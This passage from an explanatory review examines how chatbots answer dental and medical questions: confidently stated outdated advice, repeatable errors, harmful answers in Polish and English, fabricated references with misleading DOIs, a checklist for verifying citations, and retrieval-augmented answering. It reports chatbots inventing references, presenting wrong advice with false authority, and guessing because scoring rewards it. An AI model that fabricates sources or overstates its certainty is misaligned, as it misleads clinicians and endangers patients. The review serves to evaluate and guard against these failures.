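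The first-visit question was also easier because the answer is a single age that does not depend on the depth of a lesion or the state of a nerve. Three questions are too few to separate these explanations. Researchers could test them separately by comparing short factual questions whose answers have recently changed with equally short ones whose answers have stayed the same.

No chatbot was reliable across all three questions. Bard was almost completely wrong on early decay, scoring 1, but it scored 8.5 and 9 on the other two questions. A dentist who had tested it only on those two, pulp capping and the first visit, would have had good reason to trust its answer on early decay.

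### Why a confident tone hides errors

Giannakopoulos and colleagues warn that the chatbots presented wrong answers in an "indisputable, expert manner", which could mislead a clinician who has not followed recent developments. One grader said that an answer from ChatGPT-3.5 could have come from a dentist who knew the literature fairly well but was not completely up to date.

A colleague who is unsure usually hesitates, qualifies the answer or suggests asking someone else. A language model learns its style from textbooks, articles and example answers, most of which state things firmly. It can state a superseded recommendation as firmly as a current one, so readers can tell little from the tone about whether the content is right. Correct technical terms and a clear structure mislead readers further, because people who answer this way usually know the subject. Asking the chatbot how sure it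 is helps only if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The graders found the errors because they had the reference answer. Dentists usually ask a chatbot because they don't have that answer, so errors are hardest for them to notice when they most need it.

### The same wrong answer every time

Repeatability measures only whether a chatbot's answers agree with each other, so a dentist who asks a question again in a new conversation and gets the same answer can't conclude that it is correct. A chatbot asked the pulp-capping question ten times could give the same wrong answer every time.

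| Chatbot | Current material | Superseded material | Accuracy | Chance that two of its answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 times | 10 times | 0% | 100% |
| B | 7 times | 3 times | 70% | 53% |

Chatbot A is always wrong and gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, so asking again exposes none of its errors. Asking again does expose many of chatbot B's errors, because two answers from B have a 47% chance of conflicting, which would give the dentist a reason to check a guideline, and only a 7% chance of both being wrong.

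*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls A's kind of mistake a self-consistent error and defines it exactly. The model answers once using the most likely token at every step, then 15 more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If all 16 answers have the same meaning and that meaning is wrong, the error is self-consistent.

In *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, Llorente de Pedro, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on 30 cases of reversible pulpitis, an inflammation of the pulp that can heal without root-canal treatment. In October 2025, they entered each case 30 times, with an X-ray and the results of clinical tests. ChatGPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 97% of its 900 answers, but the graders accepted only 42 of its 900 descriptions of the X-ray findings (4.7%). In 18 of the 30 cases, they marked all 30 descriptions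 incorrect. More than half of the 42 correct descriptions came from a single case.

The errors in the descriptions were mostly about the crown of the tooth, where the decay was. The grades were very repeatable, although the wording of the wrong descriptions may have varied. The high score for diagnosis is weaker evidence than it seems, because every case had the same diagnosis. A program that always answered "reversible pulpitis" would have scored 100%, and the test cannot show whether ChatGPT-5 would have recognised a pulp that could no longer heal.

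Some errors do not recur every time a question is repeated. *Accuracy and response repeatability of three large language models* (Antony, Harikrishnan and Jayasheelan, 2026) tested Gemini 3, ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 and Claude 3.5 in early 2026, asking each the same 60 multiple-choice questions nine times over three days. All three answered about 98% or 99% correctly, and none gave the same wrong answer in all nine sessions. ChatGPT's nine errors fell on seven questions, so it answered every question correctly in at least six of the nine sessions. Taking the most frequent answer to each question would have given both ChatGPT and Gemini a perfect score. But the questions came from an undergraduate course and included the correct answer among the options, and asking again helps most when a chatbot usually answers correctly and makes only occasional errors.

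### Thirty days of questions about dental trauma

Lisboa, Braido and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results from a true-or-false test over 30 days in *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma*. They wrote 60 statements based on the guidelines of the International Association of Dental Traumatology. One was that a dentist should never replant a knocked-out baby tooth. This is true because replanting could damage the permanent tooth developing underneath. A knocked-out permanent tooth, however, should usually go back in as quickly as possible, so a child could lose a permanent tooth if a chatbot confused the two.

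Every afternoon for 30 days in February and March 2025, one researcher put the 60 statements in Portuguese to five free chatbots twice, once without context and once with an instruction to answer as a dentist following the latest guidelines. This produced 18,000 answers. Copilot was right 91% of the time, DeepSeek 90%, Meta AI and ChatGPT about 88%, and Gemini 86%. The instruction made no significant difference.

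The chatbots' accuracy hardly changed from day to day but varied widely between questions. Lisboa and colleagues estimated that the chance of a correct answer had a standard deviation of 4.81 between questions and 0.32 between days, measured in log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. If a chatbot answered a question correctly 90% of the time, it would still be right about 87% of the time on a day one standard deviation worse than average, but only about 7% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder.

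The chatbots answered most questions correctly almost every day and got the same few wrong almost every day, so their errors were not random. A dentist who asked one of those few questions again the next day would most likely have received the same wrong answer.

The 18,000 answers concern only 60 statements, so Lisboa and colleagues correctly based their confidence intervals on the number of statements. The intervals are 84% to 98% for Copilot and 77% to 95% for Gemini, and Copilot's lead over Gemini is about three statements. Their pairwise tests nevertheless found Copilot and DeepSeek significantly better than ChatGPT and Gemini. The statistical model accounted for some statements being harder than others and for results varying between days, but apparently not for a particular chatbot getting a particular statement wrong every day. It therefore probably overstates how certain the ranking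 is.

It is also unclear exactly which models the researchers tested. They list Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, but Google and Meta released these in April 2025, after the stated test period.

### Open questions asked nine times

Open answers can vary more between attempts than true-or-false ones. İlgenli, Avcı and Köse (2026), in *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, tested this with 26 open questions on root-canal treatment and related care. They put every question to five chatbots on three days in July 2025, a week apart, in three separate sessions each day. Two endodontists (root-canal specialists) then scored the 1,170 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written them.

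ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and ScholarGPT, an academic version of ChatGPT, did not differ significantly in accuracy, but some scored more consistently from day to day than others. The researchers measured this consistency with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and counts close scores as partial agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.73 for Gemini and from 0.46 to 0.59 for ScholarGPT. Chatbots with similar average accuracy can therefore differ in how likely they are to answer the same question well one day and poorly on another.

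The fifth chatbot, MedGebra, scored lower than the others and was the least consistent, with kappa values between 0.24 and 0.74. Its developers trained it on Saudi Arabian medical guidelines, but İlgenli and colleagues graded it against American and European ones, which may have lowered its score.

The researchers found a significant difference between sessions on the same day (p = 0.048) but not between days (p = 0.054). These p-values are nearly the same, so they don't suggest that the time of day matters more than the date. The result shows that a single round of questions, as in the 2023 and 2024 comparisons, can miss variation.

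### Harmful answers in Polish and English

Repeating a question can also show whether a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice. For *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions like those patients ask online. Ten asked for information, ten asked for advice, and ten contained false claims or asked about harmful treatments. Between March and June 2025, the researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and two models trained specifically on Polish, Bielik and PLLuM. They collected five answers to each question because the models' settings allowed some random variation in wording.

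According to the abstract, this design produced 2,700 answers, but 30 questions, six models, five repeats and two languages make only 1,800. According to the methods section, the models gave the other 900 answers with a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question) that told them to answer safely.

The researchers report 3,300 ratings of Polish answers and 2,100 of English ones. Two dentists rated every answer, so there were 1,650 Polish and 1,050 English answers. If all six models had answered in both languages, and only the Polish questions had come with a system prompt, the total would be the same, but there would have been 1,800 Polish and 900 English answers. The reported figures would fit if the two Polish models answered only in Polish and three of the others also received the system prompt in English. In that case, 1,500 answers came without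 a system prompt and 1,200 with one.

Two dentists labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury, damage to teeth or a dangerous delay, or if it gave a wrong dose or contradicted modern medical knowledge. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama had a harm rate of 56%. This is the share of questions for which at least one dentist labelled at least one of the five answers harmful. The abstract incorrectly describes it as a share of outputs.

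The share of individual answers that were harmful must have been lower than 56%. If every answer independently had a 15% chance of a harmful label, about 56% of questions would receive at least one such label in five attempts (1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56). Some questions are more likely than others to get harmful answers, so the share of harmful answers lies between 15% and 56%. A patient who asks once faces this lower risk. The higher figure is also relevant to a company that answers the same question for thousands of patients, because even an occasional harmful answer will reach someone.

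A third of the questions were deliberately risky, so the 56% is also not the rate for ordinary dental questions. The risky questions produced the most harmful answers. For example, when asked about whitening teeth or relieving toothache at home, models suggested substances that could damage the teeth.

The system prompt reduced the harm rate to 30%. Mysior and colleagues call this reduction an upper bound on the prompt's benefit, because they wrote the prompt after seeing the questions and the first answers. The prompt also made some answers so brief that they no longer helped the patient. The two dentists agreed fairly well on harm (kappa 0.72) but poorly on whether an answer contained a factual error or an invented term (kappa 0.39), so the results on harm are more trustworthy.

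Of the four models tested in both English and Polish, only Llama had a harm rate that differed greatly between the languages. Its rate was 50% in English (30 of 60 answers) and 93% in Polish (56 of 60). There were only 30 questions, so these totals probably combine answers with and without the system prompt. The difference between languages was not significant for Claude, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini.

The researchers recommend training models for specific languages. Training on Polish text may help, but it did not guarantee safe answers. Bielik produced fewer harmful answers in Polish than Llama, although it is a much smaller model. PLLuM was also trained on Polish text, but most of its answers were harmful.

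### Other languages

Other dental researchers have mostly found somewhat better answers in English. In *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, a study of dental emergencies, chatbots were slightly more accurate in English than in Arabic or Chinese. In *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about complete dentures. Experts rated the English answers higher than the Turkish ones, and the English answers varied less in meaning when the researchers repeated the questions. In Turkish, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning affected how stable the answers were.

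Grok gave the most stable answers in that study. GPT-4o had the highest average quality score, but its lead was not shown to be statistically significant.

Chatbots do not always answer better in English. Lisboa and colleagues cite a study on diagnosing diseases of the pulp and surrounding tissue, in which chatbots were right 63.1% of the time in Portuguese and 60.2% in English. Outside dentistry, *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared Arabic and English answers for people with diabetes who fast. Overall, 13.8% of the Arabic answers and 8.0% of the English ones were harmful or contradicted the guidelines, but the effect of language on safety was not significant (p = 0.064). For ChatGPT, the rate was higher in English (15.2%) than in Arabic (10.9%).

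## Invented and incorrect references

References let a dentist check a chatbot's answer against the trial or guideline behind it. However, chatbots sometimes cite papers that do not exist, or real papers that have little to do with the claim. Few dental researchers have counted these errors, so much of the detailed evidence comes from medicine.

### Existence, details and support

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. A reference to a real work can have the wrong authors, title, year or page numbers. A reference with correct details can also be attached to a claim that the work does not support.

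A reference can be real and still not support the claim it is cited for, so each needs a separate check. For example, a chatbot could give the correct authors, journal and year for the 1998 randomised trial on wisdom teeth and cite it as proof that removing wisdom teeth prevents crowding. A dentist who only looked up the title would find the paper as described, but the trial found no clear difference in crowding between patients who had the teeth removed and those who kept them.

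*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) adds that a source's study design, date and population must also suit the reader's purpose. It describes an earlier evaluation, SourceCheckup, in which working links did not ensure that the cited sources fully supported the answers.

Most researchers check only whether a cited work exists and whether its details are correct, because judging whether it supports the chatbot's claim means reading it. They also define "hallucination" differently. Some count a misspelt author's name, while others count only works that do not exist, so a "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without its definition.

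### How a model writes a reference to a paper nobody wrote

A language model writes a reference like any other text, one likely token after another. If a dentist asks for evidence on wisdom teeth and crowding, the model may start with the surname of a real orthodontist, because that name often appears near these words in its training text, and add likely co-authors. It then builds a title from the words of the question and stock phrases such as "a systematic review", and adds an orthodontic journal, a year, a volume and page numbers in the journal's usual format. Each part fits the parts before it, but nothing in this process checks that they all belong to one paper.

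*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from marketing. A model cited a nonexistent article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" by Chitturi and three co-authors, with a journal, volume and pages. Some of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal's name came from different real publications, and the rest was invented.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested models on 50 computer science topics and found that author names were the least accurate citation field for every model. This is probably because a model can piece together a plausible title from the topic, but the topic gives little information about who wrote the paper.

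Many references are nevertheless correct. One explanation is that prediction reproduces a reference correctly when the training text repeats it often enough. This is simpler than the explanation Walters and Wilder (2023) suggested in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT may try to recognise references and copy them exactly. They argued that if ChatGPT relied on prediction alone, we might expect all its references to be wrong. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of repetition in the training text. References to highly cited papers were more accurate, and beyond about 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. Few orthodontic papers are cited that often, so a chatbot that cites from memory probably does worse in orthodontics than on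 the famous papers of larger fields.

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mental health. GPT-4o wrote two literature reviews on each of three disorders. It fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only six reviews.

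A model could avoid inventing a reference by saying that it knows of no suitable paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that training and testing discourage such answers. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score.

Asking a chatbot for its sources after it has answered can also produce invented references. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots without web search 20 patient questions about rosacea, a chronic skin disease, and requested full references for the sources used after each answer. The models had not looked anything up, so they could only write references that fitted the answer. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references for every question. Depending on the question, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's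 were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, which saves the reader from searching for papers that do not exist, though it seems less helpful at first.

### Real identifiers that lead to the wrong paper

Most journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article's web page. Articles in PubMed, a free database of medical research, also have a PubMed number (PMID). Both follow patterns that a model can imitate.

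The DOI of the 2023 dental study by Giannakopoulos and colleagues is 10.2196/51580, where 10.2196 is the publisher's code. The DOI of the mental health study by Linardon and colleagues is 10.2196/80371. A model that has learned this pattern can add any five-digit number to the code, and the result may be the DOI of another of the publisher's articles. An invented PubMed number is even more likely to match a real record, because PubMed numbers its records in sequence and has tens of millions of them.

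GPT-4o gave a DOI with 33 of the 35 references it fabricated for Linardon and colleagues. Of these DOIs, 12 did not work and 21 led to real but unrelated articles. A reader who checked only whether the link opened would have accepted those 21 references.

### The record from 2023

Bing Chat added references that Giannakopoulos and colleagues had not asked for, apparently because the questions used formal, scientific language. Some of these references did not exist, and others led to irrelevant documents. The researchers did not count them, so their study shows that the problem occurred in dentistry but not how often.

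Walters and Wilder combined six early studies of ChatGPT and found that 51% of 732 references were fabricated. The rates ranged from 17% in a medical study by Athaluri and colleagues to 94% in a geography study by Day, which had only 18 references. One radiology study, by Wagner and Ertl-Wagner, supplied 343 of the 732 references, and 64% of those were fabricated. The rate across the other five studies was about 39%. The combined figure therefore depends heavily on one study and does not describe a typical ChatGPT answer of the time.

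Walters and Wilder's own experiment is more informative because they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 essay topics in April 2023. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. Among the references to real works, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had substantial errors. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references were therefore real and free of substantial errors, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's.

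Nearly all the fabricated articles supposedly appeared in real journals. A familiar journal name is therefore no evidence that an article exists.

### The Reference Hallucination Score

In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard way to score invented and incorrect references, after consulting librarians and physicians. A reference gets two penalty points each for a missing or incorrect title, journal, author list or DOI, and one point each for problems with the publication date, web link or relevance. The total ranges from 0 for a faultless reference to 11 for one that fails on every item.

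The researchers gave six chatbots ten medical prompts, each asking for ten references.

| Chatbot | References produced | Wrong titles | Wrong DOIs | Judged irrelevant | Median score (0–11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 | 82 | 89 | 77 | 11 |
| Bing | 70 | 46 | 53 | 50 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 95 | 41 | 73 | 63 | 7 |
| Elicit | 100 | 0 | 4 | 58 | 1 |
| SciSpace | 100 | 0 | 8 | 60 | 1 |
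| Bard | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Elicit and SciSpace, two tools designed for finding research papers, did far better than the general chatbots. But more than half of their references failed the test for relevance, so a low score does not mean a reference was useful. The test was also crude, because a reference passed if the prompt's keywords appeared in its title, abstract or keyword list, even if its results contradicted the claim. For example, the 1998 wisdom-tooth trial would score 0 if it were cited accurately but for the wrong conclusion.

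The total also combines fabrication with careless errors. A real paper cited with a shortened title, one misspelt author, no DOI and the wrong date scores 7, although a dentist could find it within a minute. A fabricated paper with a real journal's name and a plausible date might score only slightly higher.

In March 2026, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues, in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, tested free chatbots with a simpler version of the score, which gives one point for each error in the title, authors, journal, year and DOI. They objected that Aljamaan and colleagues had told the chatbots exactly which details to supply, which ordinary users rarely do. Their own prompts, in Italian, asked only for a literature review citing ten articles on a topic. Each chatbot received three such prompts three times, so each was asked for 90 references. Grok supplied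 71 that matched a real article exactly, ChatGPT 46 and Meta AI none. Perplexity did poorly partly because it often cited web pages and reports instead of the requested articles, rather than because it invented details.

### References on a periodontology examination

Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, provide the most detailed dental figures. They used 331 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 examination for American dentists training as gum specialists. GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 had to choose an answer, state their confidence as a percentage and give verifiable references with identifiers, while GPT-4.0 only had to answer.

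One evaluator with specialist training searched for the references. The evaluator rated a reference completely valid if it existed and supported the information given, partially correct if it was real but had minor errors or supported only part of the claim, and critically wrong if it was fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated.

Dhaimade and Henderson report the number of "hallucinated" references but do not count each category separately. Their number apparently includes both partially correct and critically wrong references, because the share of references left over matches the share they describe as fully verified. The table labels these remaining references "fully valid".

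| Model and format | Correct answers | References graded | Fully valid | Partially correct or critically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, one question at a time | 287 of 331 (87%) | 322 | 304 (94%) | 18 (6%) |
| GPT-5.0, one question at a time | 279 of 331 (84%) | 328 | 223 (68%) | 105 (32%) |
| GPT-5.0, whole examination at once | 259 of 331 (78%) | 262 | 127 (48%) | 135 (52%) |

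The article attributes the 105 faulty references to GPT-4.0 in one place, but that model did not have to give references. The researchers considered most of the faulty references critically wrong.

When asked one question at a time, Claude and GPT-5.0 answered almost equally well, but GPT-5.0 gave nearly six times as many faulty references. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the models themselves, because the researchers used the chatbots' ordinary websites with default settings and do not report whether either one searched the web. GPT-5.0 also did much worse when it received all 331 questions in a single prompt, so the same model's error rate can vary widely with how people use it.

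The examination probably made good references easier to produce than an ordinary clinical question would. The wording of 126 questions already named a researcher, study or trial, which supplied part of the reference, and these questions got more accurate references than general factual ones. The models also cited journal articles more reliably than books. When GPT-5.0 received the whole examination at once, about 62% of its references to articles were fully valid, compared with only 36% of its references to books.

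#### Stated confidence and correct answers

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 out of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Dhaimade and Henderson instead tested whether answers with higher confidence were more likely to be correct. This is useful to know, but a model that was 99% sure of its right answers and 95% sure of its wrong ones would show this pattern and could still be far too confident overall.

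When GPT-5.0 answered one question at a time, each extra percentage point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.127 (95% interval 1.051 to 1.208), so ten extra points multiplied them by about 3.3. If answers at one level of confidence were right 80% of the time, answers given with ten points more confidence would be right about 93% of the time.

The evidence for the other two tests is weaker. The text reports a significant relationship for every test, but in the table that also accounts for a question's position in the examination, the relationship is significant only when GPT-5.0 received one question at a time. The p-value is 0.068 for GPT-5.0 with the whole examination and 0.247 for Claude. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Claude, its confidence was higher for the right answer only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by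 chance.

Even the best result gives a dentist little help in spotting errors. When the researchers used confidence to classify answers as right or wrong, they identified at most 1.9% of the wrong ones, which is consistent with one of GPT-5.0's 52 wrong answers. The figure is low partly because of this method, since when a model is right more than 80% of the time, even an answer with below-average confidence is usually more likely to be right than wrong.

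#### Good references with wrong answers

A valid reference did not make a correct answer significantly more likely in any of the three tests. With a valid reference, the odds of a correct answer were higher when GPT-5.0 received one question at a time (odds ratio 1.36), but lower when it received the whole examination (0.69) and for Claude (0.88). The intervals are wide (0.38 to 4.91 for the first test), so the data do not rule out a strong connection in either direction. It is therefore safer to conclude that the tests found no connection than that valid references and correct answers are independent.

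Claude gave some wrong answers with references that the evaluator considered fully valid. It answered 44 questions incorrectly, but only 18 of its references were faulty and nine questions had no graded reference, so at least 17 wrong answers came with a fully valid reference. These references may have supported a true statement in the explanation but not the chosen answer, or the evaluator may have checked the references' details more strictly than whether they supported the answer. A second evaluator could have shown how much these judgments vary.

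A model can state a well-known fact correctly and still give an invented or incorrect reference for it, because it can learn the fact from thousands of texts without being able to reproduce the details of any paper that established it.

### Orthodontic references from memory

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models without web search on 100 orthodontic questions. A program then searched PubMed and CrossRef, a DOI registry, for every citation. Many lookups failed for technical reasons, so the last column excludes them. Its figures represent all the citations only if the excluded ones were no better or worse than the rest.

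| Model | Not found | Lookup failed | Not found, as a share of completed lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% | 23.8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1% | 33.1% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 43.2% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 30.6% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48.9% | 28.9% | 69% |

Gemini and DeepSeek look equally reliable in the first column only because more of Gemini's lookups failed. Llama also gave more citations per answer than Claude (10.8 against 3.0), so an average Llama answer contained about five citations that the program could not find, compared with about 0.5 in an average Claude answer.

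A citation marked "not found" may still be real, because the two databases miss some books, guidelines and smaller journals. To see how often such citations were fabricated, Allaf and Ozcan checked all 143 DOIs in the 69 answers in which the program had confirmed no citations. None was registered, which is strong evidence of fabrication in those answers. However, these were the worst cases, and the check could not cover citations without a DOI.

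The share of the 500 answers with at least one hallucination of some kind also depends on how researchers count failed lookups. It is 89.8% if every unconfirmed citation counts as a hallucination and 74.2% if failed lookups do not count.

Forty-five of the questions deliberately included something invented, such as a bracket system that does not exist, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Most of the errors concerned sources, not treatment. The researchers classified 420 answers as having problems that made them harder to verify, such as a missing source or a wrong attribution, and 65 (13%) as containing an error that could change how a dentist treats a patient.

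### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

The largest of these clinical checks comes from orthopaedics. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from four guidelines into questions. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions and compared its references with PubMed. The 350 queries produced 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.13%) were fabricated and 1,350 (49.34%) were correct in all seven details checked.

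The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references, the title in 31%, the pages in 27%, the volume in 26%, the journal in 19%, the authors in 16% and the year in 7%. ChatGPT often shortened titles or combined the titles of similar studies. Some PubMed numbers were off by a digit or two, and others belonged to a different article in the same journal or volume.

Errors in the seven details tended to occur together. If they were independent, the share of fully correct references would be the product of the seven accuracy rates:

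0.63 × 0.69 × 0.73 × 0.74 × 0.81 × 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.15

The actual share was more than three times as high because the errors were concentrated in fewer references. For example, Bernstein and colleagues noticed that a wrong journal often came with a wrong volume and wrong pages. We would expect this from a model that writes a reference from left to right, because after writing the wrong journal, it is likely to continue with a volume and page numbers that fit that journal.

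Faulty references were also concentrated in certain answers. The average query produced 2,736/350, or about 7.8, references. If each had a 49.34% chance of being fully correct, independently of the others, the share of queries with no errors would be:

0.4934^7.8 ≈ 0.004

If every reference were equally likely to be wrong, 0.4% of queries, or one or two of the 350, would be expected to have no errors. In fact, 28 queries (8%) had none. Short lists explain part of the difference because they are easier to get completely right, but a rough calculation from the published range of list lengths raises the expected share only to between 1% and 2%. ChatGPT must therefore have done consistently well on some queries and badly on others. Its training may have covered some topics better, or it may have searched the web for only some of the questions. Search was available, but the researchers did not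 record when ChatGPT used it. The students may also have differed in strictness, since each graded only their own answers.

One correct reference therefore makes the others in the list somewhat more likely to be correct, but it doesn't replace checking them. Even with this clustering, 92% of the lists contained at least one error.

Bernstein and colleagues describe 49.34% as an upper bound on the share of references a clinician could rely on, because they did not check whether the papers supported ChatGPT's recommendations.

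### Why the rates do not show a trend

The table compares OpenAI's models in four studies. One of them, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026), tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies.

| Study | Model and date of test | Web search | Fabricated | Real and free of counted errors |
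|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, April 2023 | No | 55% of 222 | 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4, April 2023 | No | 18% of 414 | 62% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | Not reported | 19.9% of 176 | 44% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, February–March 2026 | Available | 7.1% of 2,736 | 49% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, March 2026 | Off | 27% of 100 | 31% |

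ChatGPT-5 in 2026 fabricated references at less than half the rate of GPT-4 in 2023, but a smaller share of its references was error-free (last column). Comparing only these two models could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether references have become more reliable. The newer model in the fifth row does worse than ChatGPT-5 on both measures.

The studies' methods differ enough to produce any of these patterns. Walters and Wilder chose broad topics suitable for first-year students, while Seifi and Seyfi asked for papers on a narrow specialty from 2020 or later. Those papers had less time to appear repeatedly in the training text. Bernstein and colleagues counted any deviation from PubMed as an error, even a small one in the title, and counted a study as fabricated if PubMed did not list it, although it might exist elsewhere. They also checked the PubMed number, which Walters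 and Wilder did not. Web search was available in one study and switched off in another.

Only the first two rows come from a direct comparison, which shows a clear improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For later models, the closest thing to a repeat is an orthopaedic study by McCavitt and colleagues, whose method Bernstein and colleagues later adapted. ChatGPT-4o mini fabricated 7.9% of 2,556 references in that study, almost the same rate as ChatGPT-5, but the guidelines, prompts and web access differed.

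Comparisons of different companies' models are also inconsistent. Seifi and Seyfi found that Grok-4 fabricated 50% of its references on 10 March 2026. Two weeks later, Grok ranked first in a test by De Caro and colleagues. They used an older free version and do not report switching off web search.

Researchers in two studies gave many models the same prompts, which makes differences between models within each study easier to interpret. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *GhostCite* (2026), invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan, and allowing online search did not consistently lower the rate. The rate varied greatly by model in both studies, but neither tested dental questions or followed successive models over several years.

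### Checking one reference

A dentist can usually check a reference in a few minutes:

1. Search for the full title in PubMed, then in Google Scholar. If nothing matches, try the most distinctive words of the title together with the first author's surname, because the chatbot may have altered the title.
2. If the work still does not appear, look at the cited volume and pages on the journal's website. If a different article fills those pages and a search of the site finds nothing, the reference is very probably fabricated. For a book or guideline, check the publisher, the issuing organisation or a library catalogue.
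3. Open the DOI or PubMed number and compare the title and authors with the reference. A working link is not enough. A broken one does not prove fabrication either, since 38% of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for real works in the study by Linardon and colleagues were wrong.
4. Read at least the abstract, and preferably the result on which the answer relies. Check that the patients, treatment and outcome match the claim, and that no retraction or newer guideline has overtaken the paper.

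An entry in another paper's reference list does not prove that a work exists, because some published papers contain fabricated references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's analysis of 100 faulty references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Two-thirds of the references were completely fabricated.

Asking the chatbot whether its reference is real is not a reliable check. Walters and Wilder cite several reports in which ChatGPT answered this question incorrectly. A clinical claim with a fabricated reference may still be correct, so the next step is to search for evidence on the claim itself.

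## Giving the chatbot access to the dental literature

A chatbot with retrieval works from documents instead of reconstructing findings and references from memory. Its answer can include evidence published after its training cutoff, and the reader can open the sources.

The comparisons of Perplexity and AlimGPT with other chatbots cannot show how much retrieval helps, because the products may have used different language models. Researchers have to test the same model with and without the documents to measure its effect.

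### From the question to a cited answer

Suppose a dentist asks a chatbot whether removing wisdom teeth will prevent crowding. The best available answer is that removal probably makes little difference, but the evidence is weak. Even if the chatbot can retrieve papers, an error at any step from searching to answering can make it miss this answer.

The software first turns the question into a search. A keyword search looks for the same words, so it can miss synonyms. *Retrieval augmented generation in dentistry* (Firoozi, Adabdokht and Lai, 2026) gives the example of "root resorption" and "external cervical resorption". Similarly, a search for titles containing both "wisdom teeth" and "crowding" would miss the review by Lyros and colleagues, which has "third molars" in its title, and the one by Amberg and colleagues, which has "anterior alignment stability" instead of "crowding".

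A search by meaning can find both. It converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, treated as arrows. The value is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Gavrilova and Galli (2026) note in *From reviews to real-time* that such a search can match a question about tooth decay with a passage about caries prevention. But according to Firoozi and colleagues, embeddings may represent rare dental terms poorly if the model that produces them was not trained on dental text.

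Either search can miss a guideline, as Bard and Bing Chat did on early decay. The Royal College of Surgeons' list of therapeutic reasons for removing wisdom teeth is useful partly because it omits crowding, so a search for passages about crowding could easily rank it too low for the chatbot to use.

The next step is to rank the results. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, searched a German guideline on mouth cancer by keyword and by meaning, then combined the two rankings:

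score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + meaning rank)

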